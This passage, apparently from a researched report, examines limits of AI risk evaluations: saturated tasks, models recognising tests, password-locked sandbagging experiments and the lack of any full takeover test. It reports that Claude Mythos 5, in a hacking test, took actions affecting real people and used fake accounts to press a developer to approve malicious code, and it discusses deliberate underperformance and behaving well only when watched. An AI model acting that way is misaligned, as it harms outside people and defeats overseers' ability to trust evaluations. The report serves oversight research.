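METR's reason for agreeing depends on limited ability, so it becomes weaker as models grow more capable and may not apply to the next one. If Anthropic had shown that its training reliably produced trustworthy models, the finding might carry over to more capable models trained in the same way. METR had already relied partly on this argument for Claude Opus 4 and 4.1 in its *Review of the Anthropic Summer 2025 Pilot Sabotage Risk Report* (2025). By October 2026, it was relying on the same argument for much more capable models.

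An argument that will eventually stop being valid can still be useful if developers have a better one ready before then. METR's criticisms suggest that Anthropic did not yet have a better one.

### Why it is getting harder to set an upper limit

To show that a model lacks an ability, evaluators need tasks that are too hard for it, and they are running out of such tasks. In June 2026 METR ran Claude Mythos 5 on 38 of its hardest software tasks. The model generally did better than an early version of Mythos Preview and solved some tasks that none of the public models METR had previously evaluated could solve. METR said the tasks could not establish an upper limit on the model's abilities.

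METR found that Mythos 5 sometimes misread subtle instructions in difficult tasks. On an open-ended research task, the model chose poor measures of success and prioritized the wrong information. METR concluded that it probably couldn't fully and reliably automate research projects lasting several weeks, but this judgment also relied on the trend in earlier models and a small amount of information from Anthropic. A trend is weak evidence against a sudden jump in ability, and Anthropic lists among the limitations of its August assessment that relevant abilities could change suddenly with scale.

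Most of Anthropic's own tests of autonomy had also become too easy by February 2026, so it based its judgment about automated research mainly on a survey of 16 employees. METR's *Review of “Risks from automated R&D” section in the Anthropic Risk Report* found that this did not adequately support the company's conclusion. In August, Anthropic said it had become less confident in its judgment about automated research because models were reaching the top of its task-based tests, according to Benzinga's *Anthropic Raises AI Risk Concerns as Claude Models Show Early Signs* (2026).

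Evaluators can write harder tasks, as METR did later in the year, but long tasks are slow to prepare. Someone usually has to do a task to find out how long it takes a person, so timing a month-long task takes a month. If the length of task that the best models can complete doubles every 3.6 months, it will quadruple in about seven months.

### When a model recognises a test

A low score is reassuring only if the model performed as well as it could. A model that detected a test for a dangerous ability could fail it deliberately. It could also behave well in a test of its values and differently elsewhere.

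Evaluators can try to detect hidden ability by training the model on the task. In 2024 Ryan Greenblatt, Fabien Roger and colleagues trained models to perform poorly unless their instructions contained a password. Further training on a small number of good demonstrations was often enough to recover the hidden performance without the password. This suggests that evaluators can expose some deliberate underperformance, at least when they can provide good examples. But evaluators have few reliable examples of how to outmanoeuvre a government, and the experiment did not test models that had chosen to hide their abilities for reasons of their own.

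Recognising a test can also make a model's good behaviour hard to interpret. The unsanctioned actions that AISI disclosed came from Claude Mythos 5 during a test of its hacking ability. Anthropic's *An alignment assessment of the UK AISI cybertesting incident* (2026) reports that the model took actions affecting real people and organisations in nine of 43 runs. AISI had deliberately given the model internet access, and the model's usual cybersecurity safeguards were off. In one case, it used fake accounts to press a real developer to approve malicious code.

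XenoSpectrum's *Anthropic's Claude Mythos 5 Used Fake Accounts to Push Malicious Code* (2026) reports that newer models behaved better, but that Anthropic and AISI disagreed about why. Training may have improved, or the newer models may have realised someone was testing them. An improvement from training should continue in ordinary use, but if the models recognised the test, the results would reveal little about how they behave when they think nobody is watching.

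In its March review of Anthropic's report on Opus 4.6, METR disagreed with the company mainly over how far the model's awareness of being tested might weaken the evidence about its alignment. In its August report, Anthropic accepts that this awareness may be more common than the company believes.

### Nobody has tested a whole takeover

No published assessment tests the full set of abilities needed for a takeover in the real world against opponents who are trying to win. Researchers measure hacking on simulated networks and persuasion in conversations with paid participants. METR's spring assessment of agents inside AI companies came closer, and found the agents much weaker at strategic judgment than at software. But it examined whether agents could run without permission, not whether they could defeat a state.

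A full test would be unacceptably dangerous, so evaluators test the abilities a takeover would require separately and infer from the results whether a model could do it. American nuclear weapons laboratories have had a similar problem since 1992, when the United States stopped explosive testing. They study components and run simulations to judge whether a warhead would still work. But they can check those simulations against records of more than 1,000 earlier explosions, while AI evaluators have no past takeovers to check their inferences against.

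Cotra, writing in her own name in *Evidence about risk should be transparent* (2026), says there are no settled methods for measuring whether an AI might try to seize control. Good results on alignment benchmarks may mean only that the model learned in training to do well on them. She adds that no company's public claims adequately cover all the important questions, and that it is hard to say with confidence how high the risk could be even a few months ahead, partly because AI research might suddenly speed up.

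Cotra wants investigators to publish as much of their evidence as possible, so that other scientists can judge the investigators' work and reach their own conclusions. She thinks METR's report on the Hugging Face attack came fairly close to this standard, though METR did not publish the instructions it gave the agents that helped analyse the evidence. METR's assessment of research acceleration at Anthropic fell much further short because of the company's redactions.
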